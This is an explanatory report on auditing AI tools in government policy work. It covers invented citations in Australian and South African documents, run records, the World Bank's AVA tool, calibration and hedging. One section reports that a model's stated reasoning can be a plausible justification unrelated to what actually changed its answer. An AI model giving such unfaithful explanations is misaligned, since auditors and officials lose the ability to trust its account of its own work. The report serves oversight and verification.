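In July 2025, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a report by the consultancy Deloitte, for which it had agreed to pay about A$440,000. The report reviewed the system that penalises unemployed people who don't meet the conditions of their benefits. Christopher Rudge, a legal researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that it credited a professor there with a book she had never written. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment and references to other academic work that didn't exist.

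Deloitte confirmed that some footnotes and references were wrong, and agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. In October the department published a corrected version, which disclosed that the team had used a language model. The original had not mentioned this. The department said that the recommendations were unchanged.

Anyone who searched a library catalogue for the book, or the judgment for the quoted words, would have found these errors within minutes. Somebody would have had to make these searches to complete a claim record, because an author can't fill in the page and passage for a book that doesn't exist. With a run record, the department would also have known before publication which parts of the report a language model had helped to write.

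### South Africa's draft AI policy

South Africa's cabinet approved a draft national policy on AI in March 2026, and the government published it for comment on 10 April. Two weeks later the news site News24 reported that at least six of the policy's 67 academic references did not exist or could not be found. Journalists had checked with the journals' editors, according to WeeTracker's *AI-Generated Fake Citations In South Africa’s AI Policy Serve Major Blunder* (2026).

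The communications department at first called these "minor referencing discrepancies" that did not affect the policy's substance, according to The Citizen's *Minister Malatsi takes the heat after reports of using fake, made-up research*. The minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft on 26 April. He said the most plausible explanation was that someone had included AI-generated citations without verifying them, according to the government news agency SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026). Malatsi later said more bluntly, "We didn't interrogate the bibliography", which Whitehead (2026) used as a headline.

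A month after the withdrawal, the department told parliament that it had traced where the references might have entered the draft and had suspended two officials (the hearing is covered in Moonstone's *AI policy rewrite begins as department traces source of fake references*). The committee's chair asked whether the officials had translated a Chilean document that already contained the fictitious references. Joburg ETC reports that the director-general replied only that this was part of the investigation.

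If the references came from Chile, a log of the department's own AI use might not show them. A drafting history would show who added each reference, when, and from which document. Without one, the department took a month to reach a tentative answer. Checking that each reference existed would have exposed the problem wherever it came from, and at five minutes each, one person could have checked all 67 in less than a day. The public will not see a new draft before March 2027, according to *South Africans Won’t See Redrafted AI Policy Before March 2027, Official Says*.

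TechCentral reports that South Africa's home affairs department also suspended two officials after finding AI-invented references in a different policy document that the cabinet had approved. The cabinet did not catch the errors in either document before approving it.

### References that exist but don't support the claim

Looking up the titles of cited publications catches only the crudest errors. In June 2026, the US Department of Health and Human Services required recipients of its teenage pregnancy prevention grants to teach "body literacy", and cited seven publications in support. A lawyer for the organisations that sued the department found that two of the publications did not exist and that three citations named real authors but the wrong journals, according to Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026).

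When the judge found articles that the department might have meant, they did not support its claims. One concerned sexually transmitted infections among adults with several partners, but the department had cited it on how adolescents make sexual decisions. *Community Health Grants Spared For Now* (Vohnoutka, 2026) reports that the judge wrote that the citations bore "a hallmark of AI-generated citations" and blocked the new grant rules. This does not prove that a language model wrote the citations, but a run record could have settled whether one did.

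| Error | Check that would have exposed it | Record the check leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Publication does not exist | Look for it in a catalogue or on the journal's site | A link or stored copy |
| Invented quotation | Search the judgment for the exact words | Page and passage |
| Real authors, wrong journal | Open the article in the journal named | Corrected reference |
| Real article, unsupported claim | Read the passage beside the claim | Verdict on support, with a reason |
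| Reference copied from another document | Compare the draft with the documents it drew on | Drafting history |

Software can do some of this checking by looking up the identification numbers that academic publishers give to articles. But many of the evaluations and reports that policy teams rely on have none, so an automatic check would flag many genuine sources. A person can also better judge whether an article on adult infections supports a claim about teenagers' decisions.

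Both the Australian and the South African departments defended the substance of documents that contained invented sources. They may have been right, but an invented source gives readers no reason to believe the claim attached to it. The writers have to find real evidence for that claim or remove it, and they can tell which claims are affected only if a record links each claim to its source.

### Why the same prompt can give a different answer

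An auditor often cannot reconstruct an output by entering the same prompt again. The most familiar reason is that the software picks each token partly at random. Setting the temperature to zero makes it choose the most probable token every time, which removes most, but not always all, of the variation.

The remaining variation arises because computers round the results of their calculations, so the order in which they add numbers can slightly change the total. In ordinary computer arithmetic, adding 0.1 and 0.2 and then 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding 0.2 and 0.3 first gives 0.6. A supplier's servers process many customers' requests together, and the number of requests can affect the order of the additions. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one ranks higher. The rest of the text may then differ, because each token depends on those before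 it.

The system may also have changed. Suppliers update models, sometimes without changing the product name, and developers rewrite the standing instructions that users never see. A tool that searches the web or a document library may find different sources in August than it did in June.

Version pinning, in which the agency requests a specific dated version of the model instead of the newest one, deals with some of this. To make a rerun fully comparable, the agency must also keep the instructions, settings and document library unchanged. Pinning doesn't remove the randomness, and it only works until the supplier retires that version. An agency that runs a downloadable model on its own computers can keep the same version for as long as it likes.

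Storing the complete output is simpler and more important than being able to regenerate it, because it preserves exactly what the official saw. But a stored output can't show whether the answer was typical. Suppose a tool gives office conversion a cost score of 8 in 60% of runs and 7 in the rest. If the stored run gave an 8, the record would contain only that score, whereas ten reruns would almost certainly produce at least one 7 and show the team that the ranking was fragile.

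Rerunning a tool is a good way to test how stable its output is, but it doesn't reliably show whether an official reported the original output honestly. An auditor may get a different answer even if the official reported the first one correctly. A matching answer may still be wrong, since models often repeat their mistakes.

### How AVA connects claims to pages

The World Bank has built a tool called AVA that creates much of this record automatically. *Learning from AVA* (Karnatak, Chatila and colleagues, 2026) describes how the tool answers questions about policy and development.

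AVA's library contains more than 4,000 World Bank reports. The software converts each report into text and divides it into paragraphs and table cells. It gives each piece a permanent identifier and records its place in the report, so AVA can cite the exact passage.

When a user asks a question, one component splits it into smaller questions. Another selects either a search for particular words or a search for passages with a similar meaning. A third follows the structure of the reports and looks for related passages until further searching adds little. The software then removes duplicates, ranks the results and assembles packets of evidence, keeping passages that contradict each other.

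A language model drafts an answer from these packets, with instructions to match every factual claim to a passage. A separate model then checks the draft sentence by sentence and scores it on coverage, the share of claims that the documents directly support, and agreement, how consistent the sources are with one another. If either score is too low, or the evidence is too thin, AVA tells the user that it cannot answer, explains why and suggests another way to ask.

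If the draft passes, the user gets an answer with page-level citations. Hovering over a citation shows the passage, and clicking it opens the report with the passage highlighted. AVA also records the version used for each run and keeps the citations, so users can export these records and audit their own work later.

This covers most of the claim and run levels, but the agreement score should be read with some caution. All the sources come from the World Bank, so several reports may agree because they share data, authors or assumptions. A user who wants to know whether the Bank's view is right has to consult other sources. AVA also can't record what an official does with an answer after copying it into a briefing, so the agency has to keep the decision record itself.

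### What happened when people used AVA

Karnatak and colleagues, most of whom work at the World Bank, studied AVA's use between May and August 2025. At first the library held about 50 reports, and AVA abstained on 40–70% of questions. On 9 July the team expanded the library to more than 4,000 reports without changing the standard of evidence, and abstention fell below 10% and stayed there. AVA could have declined a question in June and answered the same question in August, so a run record needs to identify the library as well as the model.

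The fall in the abstention rate suggests that most of the early refusals were due to gaps in the library. But a low abstention rate doesn't mean the answers are accurate, and a larger library also gives the software more passages that look relevant but aren't.

To measure AVA's benefits, the team randomly assigned 2,764 people who had signed up, 2,212 to immediate access and 552 to a waiting list. At the end, the team asked how many hours AI tools had saved each person in the past week, taking a low and a high estimate. The main comparison included everyone offered AVA, whether or not they used it (intention to treat). People offered AVA reported saving 0.6 fewer hours than those on the waiting list on the low estimate and 0.8 fewer on the high one, but neither difference was statistically significant.

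The fairest reading of this null result is that AVA saved people no more time than the chatbots it replaced. It doesn't show that AVA is useless, because the question was about all AI tools, and 80% of the people without AVA had used another AI service in the past week, compared with 24% of those who used AVA. Even this reading is uncertain, because only 11% of the group with access and 22% of the waiting list completed the final survey.

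Karnatak and colleagues also compared people who returned to AVA with people who used it in only one session. They estimate that returning users gained between 1.8 and 3.3 hours a week relative to the others, but the evidence is weak (p < 0.10). Both groups reported saving less time at the end than at the start. On the low estimate, the time saved fell by about 2.8 hours for one-session users and 0.9 hours for returning users, and the estimated gain is the difference between these falls. The paper's abstract gives a larger range of 2.4–3.9 hours, which matches the estimated gain plus the gap that already existed between the groups. People also chose whether to return, and those who found AI helpful anyway were probably more likely to do so.

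The case for AVA rests more on whether people can verify its answers than on time, which is what the trial measured. Of 20 users the team interviewed, 17 gave the citations the top rating for usefulness. They said they checked selectively, usually when a claim was surprising or contained a number, and none reported a citation that failed to match its claim. This is encouraging, though people who check only surprising claims won't notice an error that sounds right. Users in a short survey inside the tool were less enthusiastic, with 65% of 100 finding the citations relevant.

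Most interviewees preferred the tool to abstain rather than make up an answer. One called "I don't know" half the answer, because it pointed to a gap in the research, but another said they would turn to Google if the tool repeatedly refused to answer. An agency that wants its staff to keep using an auditable tool therefore has to give it a large enough library, or they will take their questions to a tool that leaves no audit trail.

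### A complete record of a wrong answer

A tool can document everything it does and still give wrong answers. *Policy-as-Skill* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) presents a system that packages an organisation's rules on a subject with instructions for applying them. Each package specifies which documents to search, what evidence an answer needs, when a person must review the case and what the audit record must contain.

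The researchers tested the system on 600 invented cases about matters such as data protection and cloud computing. For each case, it had to decide whether the rules prohibited something, allowed it under conditions or required a person to review it.

| Method | Correct decisions | Citations that point to retrieved evidence | Audit fields completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 28.5% | 100% | 81.2% |
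| Language model with retrieved documents | 49.8% | 99.4% | 81.2% |
| Policy-as-Skill with audit | 53.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Policy-as-Skill with audit and fixed rules | 61.2% | 100% | 100% |

The version with auditing had perfect scores for its citations and records, yet it got only 53.8% of decisions right. Answering "needs review" every time would have scored 45.3%. Wrong decisions could still get perfect citation and record scores because a citation counted as correct if it pointed to something the system had retrieved, even if the passage didn't support the decision, and an audit record counted as complete if every field had an entry.

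The 53.8% figure is weak evidence about the tools that agencies now buy, because the test used a small model and eleven short policy documents written for the purpose, and a single expert decided the right answers. A stronger model would probably do better, but its audit records could be just as complete when it was wrong. An agency that reports "100% of outputs fully audited" has therefore not told the public how many were correct.

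The researchers could still use the records to find out what the fixed rules, which could override the model's decision, had done. Adding the rules raised overall accuracy from 53.8% to 61.2%. But they changed 401 of the 600 decisions. They corrected 181, made 137 right answers wrong, and replaced one wrong answer with another in 83. Nearly all of the benefit came from 150 cases of conflicting policies, where the right answer was always "needs review". On the other 450 cases, the rules cut accuracy from 58.2% to 48.2%. An agency could examine its human reviewers in the same way if it keeps both the tool's original output and the final version, and later establishes which was right.

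### A model's reasons may not be the real ones

Many language models can write out reasoning before or after giving an answer. This text may not be a reliable audit trail, because a model produces it in the same way as any other text. It may be a plausible argument for the answer without being what led to it.

In the experiment on policy effects, a false sentence in the prompt about what analysts believed made the models much less accurate. Suppose a model changes its answer because of such a sentence, then justifies the new answer by discussing the labour market. Each step of the justification might be reasonable, but it would not mention the sentence that changed the answer. An auditor who has the full prompt can delete that sentence, rerun the question several times and see whether the answer changes, but the explanation alone would give an auditor no reason to try this.

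Another approach is to divide the analysis into steps and let ordinary software do as many as possible. *LLM Driven Processes to Foster Explainable AI* (Pehlke and Jansen, 2025) describes a system in which a language model lists the factors in a problem and scores from 0 to 3 how strongly each one affects each of the others. Ordinary software then adds up the scores and sorts the factors into types, such as those that mainly drive change and those that mainly react to it. An auditor can repeat the calculation and confirm that the classification followed from the scores.

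Nobody can be as certain why the model gave a particular score as they can be about the documented calculations that use it. Pehlke and Jansen say they do not aim to make the model's internal computations transparent. They ran the system 100 times on a logistics problem that people had already analysed by the same method, and on average it matched 55.5% of the 26 factors. The human analysis isn't definitive, so some of the differences may be reasonable. But a team that received one of these analyses would get fully documented calculations based on a debatable list of factors.

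A model's stated reasons are worth storing because they contain claims an expert can check. The record should label them as model-generated text and keep them separate from the evidence.

### What a trail costs

Storage is usually the smallest cost. Suppose a policy unit makes 2,000 runs a month and each retrieves 50 pages of text, at about 3 kilobytes a page. Storing all of that text would take about 300 megabytes a month. Scanned documents and images take far more space, but the unit can store each one once and refer to it by its hash.

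Claim records take more staff time than run records, because software can fill in a run record but a person has to judge whether a passage supports a claim. At two minutes per claim, a briefing with 40 claims would need 80 minutes. The tool in the Central Bank of Ireland's trial saved 17 minutes on the documents task, so full claim records could easily take more time than a tool saves. An agency could log every run automatically and write full claim records only for the claims that a recommendation depends on.

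Logging prompts makes privacy harder to manage. A social worker who asks an AI tool to summarise an assessment puts a client's medical and family history into the prompt, and the log then holds a second copy. Agencies can replace names with case numbers, restrict who may open the log and delete entries after a set time. But if they delete an entry before the client's right to appeal runs out, they destroy evidence the client may need.

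Policy teams have a similar problem with confidential documents, such as advice to the cabinet. *Generative AI for FFRDCs* (Maiya, 2025), written for research centres that serve the US government, recommends running models on the organisation's own computers when the material is sensitive. It also suggests automatic checks that compare outputs with their source documents. Running models in-house keeps the documents and the log away from an outside supplier, but it doesn't protect them from people inside the agency, so the log needs the same access rules as the documents.

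Suppliers may refuse to disclose the standing instructions in their product, or show only a summary of the model's reasoning. An agency has the most power to change this before it signs the contract, when it can insist on dated version numbers, notice of updates and the right to export its logs. If the supplier won't reveal its instructions, it could at least give each set a version number, so that an auditor can see when they changed.

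The design of the record can also affect the decision. If officials have to give a reason only when they reject the tool's recommendation, as Privacy International says of the Home Office's immigration tool, they have an incentive to agree with it. Asking for a short reason in both cases would remove that incentive, although busy officials might soon paste in the same sentence every time.

An audit trail exposes errors only if someone checks it. The Australian and South African documents had public reference lists, and outsiders found the invented sources by looking them up. Most policy briefings are never released outside government, so no outside researcher or journalist will check their references. An invented reference in a briefing could go unnoticed for years unless the agency assigns someone to trace a few records back to their sources each month.

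## How should a tool state its uncertainty, and do users respond to it?

An official who reads a briefing before a decision needs to know which claims to doubt. A tool can help by stating how uncertain each claim is, whereas an audit trail helps people find errors afterwards. Developers can measure how accurate these statements are for factual claims, but not for recommendations that have no right answer. In experiments, people responded only modestly to stated confidence, and hedges often disappeared when a language model rewrote the text.

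### Five reasons to doubt a policy answer

| Source of uncertainty | Example from the housing comparison | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Weak or conflicting evidence | Two evaluations disagree about whether rent subsidies push rents up | Better studies |
| Missing documents | The library has no survey of the city's empty offices | A wider search, or a new survey |
| Model error | The tool leaves fire-safety work out of a cost | Checking the claim against its source |
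| Variation between runs | Office conversion scores 8 for cost in one run and 7 in the next | Repeating the run and reporting the spread |
| Contestable choice of method | Fairness counts for 30% of the total, or for 40% | Showing the result under each choice |

A single rating such as "80% confident" combines all five, although they call for different responses. Running the tool again shows how much its answers vary, but it can't make up for missing survey data. Checking a figure against its source catches a misreading, but the source may be weak.

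*The AQuA Book* (Government Analysis Function, 2025), the UK's guidance on the quality of government analysis, gives a common classification of uncertainties as known knowns, known unknowns and unknown unknowns. A tool cannot list the unknown unknowns, so its statement of uncertainty is always incomplete. The book also describes an assumptions log, which records each assumption, its effect and reliability, who made it and who signed it off. If a language model picks a calculation method without mentioning it, the log will omit that assumption.

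### How much can the choice of method matter?

AI agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, can disagree about method without any of them making a mistake, just as human analysts can. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, gave 150 Claude agents the same data on trading in a large American stock fund from 2015 to 2024 and asked, among other things, how trading volume had changed. Agents that measured volume in dollars typically found growth of 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares typically found a fall of 4.6% a year. An analyst who ran a single agent would have received one of these answers with no sign that the other existed.

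Running the same model repeatedly may not reveal alternative ways to analyse the data. 87% of the Claude Sonnet agents chose one measure of market efficiency, and all of the Claude Opus agents chose another. All 150 agents estimated the change with the same kind of trend regression, though their instructions may have steered them towards one. In an earlier study, 58% of the human teams used a method that no agent chose.

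Agents can also agree for bad reasons. When Gao and Xiao showed each agent the five highest-rated reports, 87% of the agents measuring volume in dollars switched to shares, and 68% of those counting shares switched to dollars. The researchers attributed the switching to imitation.

They then had agents map the choices behind ten published papers from a management journal. For each paper, one agent listed between 138 and 266 options across 10 to 28 decisions, such as which observations to include and how to define the outcome. A second agent rated each option's validity before anyone had calculated a result. A third ran the combinations of options, and a fourth checked the code.

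Gao and Xiao counted a published conclusion as surviving a combination if the effect kept its direction and was statistically significant. Across 1,755 combinations, the effect usually kept its direction but often wasn't significant. For two papers, no combination supported the published conclusion, and for another, 47% did. One paper's conclusion depended heavily on how the outcome was defined. It survived in 58% of the combinations that used the published definition and 2% of those that used an alternative.

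These percentages are not probabilities that a paper is right, because they give every combination equal weight, even when several are nearly identical, and depend on which options an AI agent accepted as valid. The researchers also hand-picked some of the ten papers. Knowing which choice changes the conclusion is more useful to a policy analyst, who can explain that choice to a minister in a briefing. The method cost $28–96 per paper, so a policy unit could afford it for the one or two studies behind a major recommendation, if it could get the original data.

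### Calibration in numbers

Suppose an agency tests a tool on 150 factual claims and compares the tool's stated confidence with the results.

| Stated confidence | Claims | Correct | Actual accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 78 | 78% | 12 points |
| 60% | 50 | 31 | 62% | 2 points |

The usual summary is the expected calibration error, which averages the gaps and gives larger groups more weight. Here it is (100/150) × 12 + (50/150) × 2, or about 8.7 points. The average doesn't show which confidence levels are unreliable. The tool's 60% is about right, but 22 of the 100 claims at 90% are wrong, when an official would expect 10.

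A low calibration error doesn't make a tool's confidence useful. The tool in the example is right 72.7% of the time overall. If it gave every claim 72.7% confidence, its calibration error would be zero, but an official couldn't tell which claims to check first. An agency should therefore also check whether confident claims are right more often than doubtful ones. In the example, confident claims are right more often by 16 percentage points.

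The size of the test also matters, because with only 50 claims in the lower group, 31 correct answers are compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 48% to 75%.

Researchers often get a model's confidence by asking it for a whole number from 0 to 100 after it has answered. This stated confidence is seldom based on the model's past accuracy. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) reports that such ratings track the model's commitment to its answer more closely than whether the answer is right. An agency can correct for overconfidence by relabelling the ratings, so that the tool in the example displays 78% when the model gives 90%. The correction holds only for similar questions and the same version of the model.

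### What abstention costs

The agency could instead have the tool abstain whenever its confidence is below 90%. The accuracy of its answers would rise from 72.7% to 78%, but it would answer only two-thirds of the questions.

By abstaining on 50 questions, the tool withholds 19 wrong answers and 31 right ones. If staff do without those answers, abstaining is worthwhile when a wrong answer does more than about 1.6 times as much harm as a right one does good (31 ÷ 19). The harm from an invented legal duty in a ministerial briefing easily exceeds that threshold, but the harm from a weak suggestion in a list of ideas for an early meeting probably doesn't. If staff research the 50 questions themselves at 15 minutes each, the work takes 12.5 hours, and 22 of the 100 answers the tool did give are still wrong.

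A refusal is more useful when the tool explains it. If a document is missing, someone can look for it. The World Bank's AVA, for example, abstained far less often after its library grew. If good studies conflict, a larger library may not help, and the minister should know about the conflict.

### When there is no right answer

Measuring a tool's calibration requires counting how many of its claims were right. Nobody can do this when a tool gives 80% confidence to a recommendation that a city build council homes, because whether the recommendation is right depends partly on values and nobody will see what the other options would have achieved. An agency can test only the factual predictions in the recommendation, such as what each home will cost.

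Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, propose measuring epistemic warrant instead, which they define as the range of circumstances over which a recommendation has support. Nobody can observe this range directly, so they estimate it by varying the question and seeing when the model's recommendation changes. In the housing example, the tests might look like this.

| Test | Example | Label if the recommendation changes |
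|---|---|---|
| Repeat the question | Ask ten times which of two options is better for this city | No warrant |
| Reword it | Swap the order of the options, or ask which is worse | No warrant |
| Narrow the context | Specify that most of the empty offices are 1960s towers | Conditional warrant |
| Broaden or shift the context | Ask about all British cities, or about a rural district | Basic warrant |

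A recommendation is labelled according to the first test it fails, and a recommendation that passes every test has strong warrant. A change under the third test points to a condition that the analyst has to check, in this case what kind of offices the city has, but it doesn't make the original recommendation wrong.

Vardi and Sedoc tried the method on 100 choices between two options, using seven models. Depending on the model, 25 to 81 of the recommendations had no warrant. A recommendation made with high confidence could still lack warrant. When asked whether a musician should sell 100 tickets for a 100-seat venue or 750 for a 1,000-seat one, two models were 100% confident in their answers, but both changed them when the researchers repeated and reworded the question. Another model was only 45% confident about whether Spanish or Russian is more useful to learn, but its answer passed every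 test.

There is some evidence that the labels are informative. For six of the seven models, recommendations tended to be labelled with stronger warrant on questions where people agreed more with one another (correlations of 0.37 to 0.59). For a separate set of 40 questions, experts decided in advance how much warrant each question allowed and, for 30 of them, which option was better. On those 30, every model recommendation labelled with any warrant matched the experts' choice. The exact labels were less reliable, matching the experts' in only 30–60% of cases.

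A single change fails a test, so even a model that gives the same recommendation 95% of the time would fail a test of ten repetitions about 40% of the time. A more serious weakness is that a consistently biased model can pass every test, as the models' repeated mistakes about policy effects suggest. The tests are therefore better at detecting unstable recommendations than at confirming sound ones. They take about 30 extra questions per recommendation, which software can ask automatically.

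### Probabilities, ranges, words and grades

A tool should give a probability for a statement that will prove true or false, such as "the scheme will open by June", and a range for a quantity, such as a cost. The range also needs a probability, because "£65,000–£90,000" might describe the most plausible values or the extremes. If a tool labels its ranges 80%, about 80% of them should contain the true figure.

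British intelligence analysts generally express uncertainty in words, according to the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025). Most of their judgements don't rest on quantitative data, so a figure such as 55% would look too precise. To stop readers from interpreting "likely" differently, they use a Probability Yardstick that ties each term to a range of probabilities. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, has its own scale.

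| UK intelligence term | Probability | IPCC term | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% | Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% | Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% | Likely | 66–100% |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% | About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% | Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% | Very unlikely | 0–10% |
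| Remote chance | Above 0% to 5% | Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The same word can mean different things on the two scales, so a tool that copies "likely" from a climate assessment into a briefing that follows the UK scale changes the claim. Printing the probability range beside the word avoids this.

Both systems also rate confidence separately from probability. British analysts rate it high, moderate or low according to the quality of their information, the rigour of their analysis and how complex or volatile the subject is. The IPCC bases its rating on the strength of the evidence and how far it agrees. Two outcomes might both be rated "likely", one based on ten consistent evaluations and the other on a single old one. The second judgement is more liable to change, but a percentage alone from a language model would not show this difference.

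Evidence grades mainly assess the studies behind a claim. GRADE, which many medical guideline panels use, has four levels of certainty, from high to very low. A policy table could include a similar grade for each claim, but the grade wouldn't cover the tool's own errors, such as misreading an excellent study.

*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) reports that people interpret "very likely", "likely", "possible", "unlikely" and "very unlikely" consistently enough to support a standard scale. It cites research in which language models interpreted such phrases much as people do, except that a model's prior belief about a statement distorted the number it assigned to a phrase. Developers can reduce this problem by setting in advance which words stand for which numbers. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) does this by matching a model's estimated confidence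 to hedging phrases, using a meta-analysis of how people understand 35 expressions.

### Do people act on stated uncertainty?

The largest experiment, *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), found small effects. It showed 5,151 American AI users a screenshot of a chatbot's answer about plant care, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some answers were wrong, including one that recommended a starting dose five times too high. Many were marked as high or low confidence with a label, a percentage (85% or 30%) or a phrase alongside source icons.

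Participants rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at an average of 3.77 on a five-point scale, and that of low-confidence answers at 3.62. Whether the answer was correct made a similarly small difference. Each person rated one screenshot and had no decision to make, so the experiment shows how people perceived the answers but not whether they would have relied on them.

People may respond weakly to stated confidence partly because they disagree about what it means. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight AI users. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or matched its source. One thought high confidence meant the chatbot had already double-checked, which would be a reason for users to check less. A policy tool should therefore explain its percentage in a few words, for example "78% of similar claims were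 correct in our tests".

Warren and colleagues also found that confident wrong answers were particularly damaging to trust, and suggest that tools may do better to err towards low confidence. That might protect a tool's reputation, but understating confidence is also miscalibration and would encourage officials to reject correct answers.

In an experiment reported in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) measured how 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants saw answers taken from Microsoft's Copilot in July 2023, half of which were wrong. For one group, half the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems".

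| What participants saw | Agreed with the tool | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Answers without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| Some first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| Some impersonal hedges ("It's not clear, but") | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No tool | – | 74.2% |

Only the first-person hedges had a significant effect. Because each question had two possible answers, the averages imply that these hedges raised the catch rate from about a third to nearly half.

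Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, so a hedge did not indicate which answers were wrong. The benefit seems to have come from general wariness, because people who saw first-person hedges were almost as accurate on the answers without them (73.6%) as on the answers with them (75.7%). Wariness helps when half of a tool's answers are wrong, but it could reduce accuracy with a much better tool. People without the tool, nearly all of whom searched the internet, did at least as well as any group that had it. Microsoft includes first-person hedges in its design guidance but warns that measures against over-reliance can have the opposite effect and need testing with a system's actual users.

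The best kind of information to show may depend on the task. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), people solved visual puzzles with a tool that was right 60% of the time. Participants who saw the tool's probability for each option corrected 37.5% of its wrong predictions, while those who saw a language model's explanation corrected 16.2%. With only 20 people per group, the differences between the four kinds of support fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055). The two groups also saw predictions from different AI models, so one set of errors may have been harder to spot.

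On verbal reasoning questions from a law-school admission test, explanations worked better than probabilities, the reverse of the earlier result. Participants corrected 47.5% of the tool's errors with explanations and 35.0% with probabilities. Those with explanations also answered more questions correctly overall (72.5% against 47.0%). Explanations may have helped because participants could check them against the text of the question. Policy analysis is closer to this task than to a visual puzzle, but explanations made people miss errors in other experiments, including the one with tables about endangered animals. An agency would need to test either format on its own material to know whether it works there.

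Cohen and colleagues also calculated how accurate the puzzle answers would have been if software had used the probabilities to choose between the tool's answer and the person's. The software would accept the tool's most probable option if it was far enough ahead of the next, and otherwise keep the person's answer. This would have achieved 69.5% accuracy, compared with 60.5% when people saw the probabilities and decided for themselves. The calculation was done afterwards on the same answers, so a new test might show a smaller gain. Still, probabilities may be more useful for deciding which cases need a person than for helping that person decide.

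Showing uncertainty in detail can discourage users from checking an answer. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports an experiment in which people clicked fewer links and did fewer web searches when they saw the uncertainty of individual relations within an answer. Highlighting individual tokens made them agree with the AI more.

### Hedges disappear when AI rewrites the text

A statement of uncertainty also has to carry over into the next draft. In a policy team, one tool might summarise an evaluation, another turn the summary into a briefing, and a third produce speaking points for the minister.

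In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) tested the effect of repeated rewriting with a version of the telephone game. They gave a language model a 195-word news story about library renovations and asked it to share the important parts with the next AI. They passed each output to a fresh copy of the model with the same instruction, for 100 steps in all, and repeated the chain 100 times.

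The name of the city always survived, but about half of the hedges were gone after a single rewrite. The story contained only two hedges, one of them a councillor's warning that the budget was "likely to increase", so this figure is rough. The instruction to share the important parts also encouraged cuts. No office would rewrite a text 100 times, but most of the loss came at the very start, so two or three rewrites could be enough to remove most hedges.

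Rewriting can also make strong claims weaker. In a second test, the researchers wrote ten versions of a short text about artificial sweeteners, ranging from very tentative to absolutely certain. The versions started between 2.4 and 7.2 on a ten-point scale of assertiveness, but after rewriting they all scored close to 4.4, so a reader could hardly have told which had started as speculation and which as established fact. Ghafouri and Ferrara also found that people rated the rewritten material as more credible and polished but remembered fewer facts from it.

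An agency could store each claim's qualifications in a separate field beside it and have ordinary software copy them unchanged into every draft. A reviewer could also compare the final wording with the claim record to catch any dropped qualification, such as "excluding fire-safety work".

### A sample statement for a minister

*The AQuA Book* describes an assurance statement, which briefly covers the checks analysts have made and the known limitations of their work. The invented example below is an assurance statement for the housing comparison, using terms from the UK intelligence scale. The probability is the housing economist's judgement, because the team has not tested the tool's calibration on questions like this one.

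> Converting empty offices is likely (55–75%) to cost between £65,000 and £90,000 per home, including fire-safety work. We have low confidence in this estimate because it relies on an evaluation from one other city. We found no survey of this city's empty offices, so we can't estimate how many are suitable for conversion. Two evaluations reached different conclusions about whether rent subsidies lead landlords to raise rents. We have assumed that they don't. If they do, subsidies would house fewer people for the same money. The ranking depends on how much fairness matters to you. Rent subsidies come first if cost counts for 40% of the total, and speed and fairness for 30% each. Council homes come first if you move more than two percentage points from cost to fairness. An AI tool compared the options. In ten runs, it scored office conversion at 8 for cost six times and at 7 four times. We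 used 7 because the evaluation's costs left out fire-safety work. Our housing economist checked every cost against its source, but nobody has checked the scores for speed. A survey of the empty offices would take six weeks and would improve this advice more than anything else.

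## Which review procedures catch errors, and how can an agency measure this?

In the sample statement for the minister, the housing economist had checked every cost against its source. This check is reassuring only if the economist would probably have noticed a wrong cost. Agencies can help reviewers notice errors in several ways, but the evidence is weakest for the cheapest ones.

| Procedure | Intended effect | Main cost | Evidence |
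|---|---|---|---|
| General warning | Makes reviewers wary | Almost none | Weak and mixed |
| Telling reviewers they are responsible | Motivates them to check | Almost none | Mixed |
| Evidence in place of an answer | Makes reviewers reason from the sources | Reading time | Fairly good, but the benefit can fade |
| Judgement before the advice | Gives reviewers a view of their own to compare | Doing part of the work twice | Mixed |
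| Training on the tool's actual errors | Shows reviewers where to look | Staff time, again after each major update | Promising, with few studies |
| Independent second reviewer | Catches what the first one missed | Doubles the checking time | Good, mostly from visual tasks |
| In-depth check of a sample | Shows how many errors get through | Expert time | Useful for measuring errors, but stops few of them |

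### Warnings

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) compared a warning with two more elaborate measures. They asked 400 people to answer two hard logic questions from the American law-school admission test and to estimate the contents of two jars from photographs. Each person answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o and then answered again. The researchers made sure that about half of the advice on the logic questions was wrong.

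One group saw plain advice. The second saw advice that ended with a reminder to verify it. The third saw advice with the words the model had been least sure of highlighted. The fourth saw an argument for an answer and had to infer the answer from it. The table covers the logic questions on which a person's first answer differed from the advice.

| Form of advice | Followed it when it was right | Rejected it when it was wrong |
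|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 44% |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 56% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% |
| With the answer left implicit | 58% | 63% |

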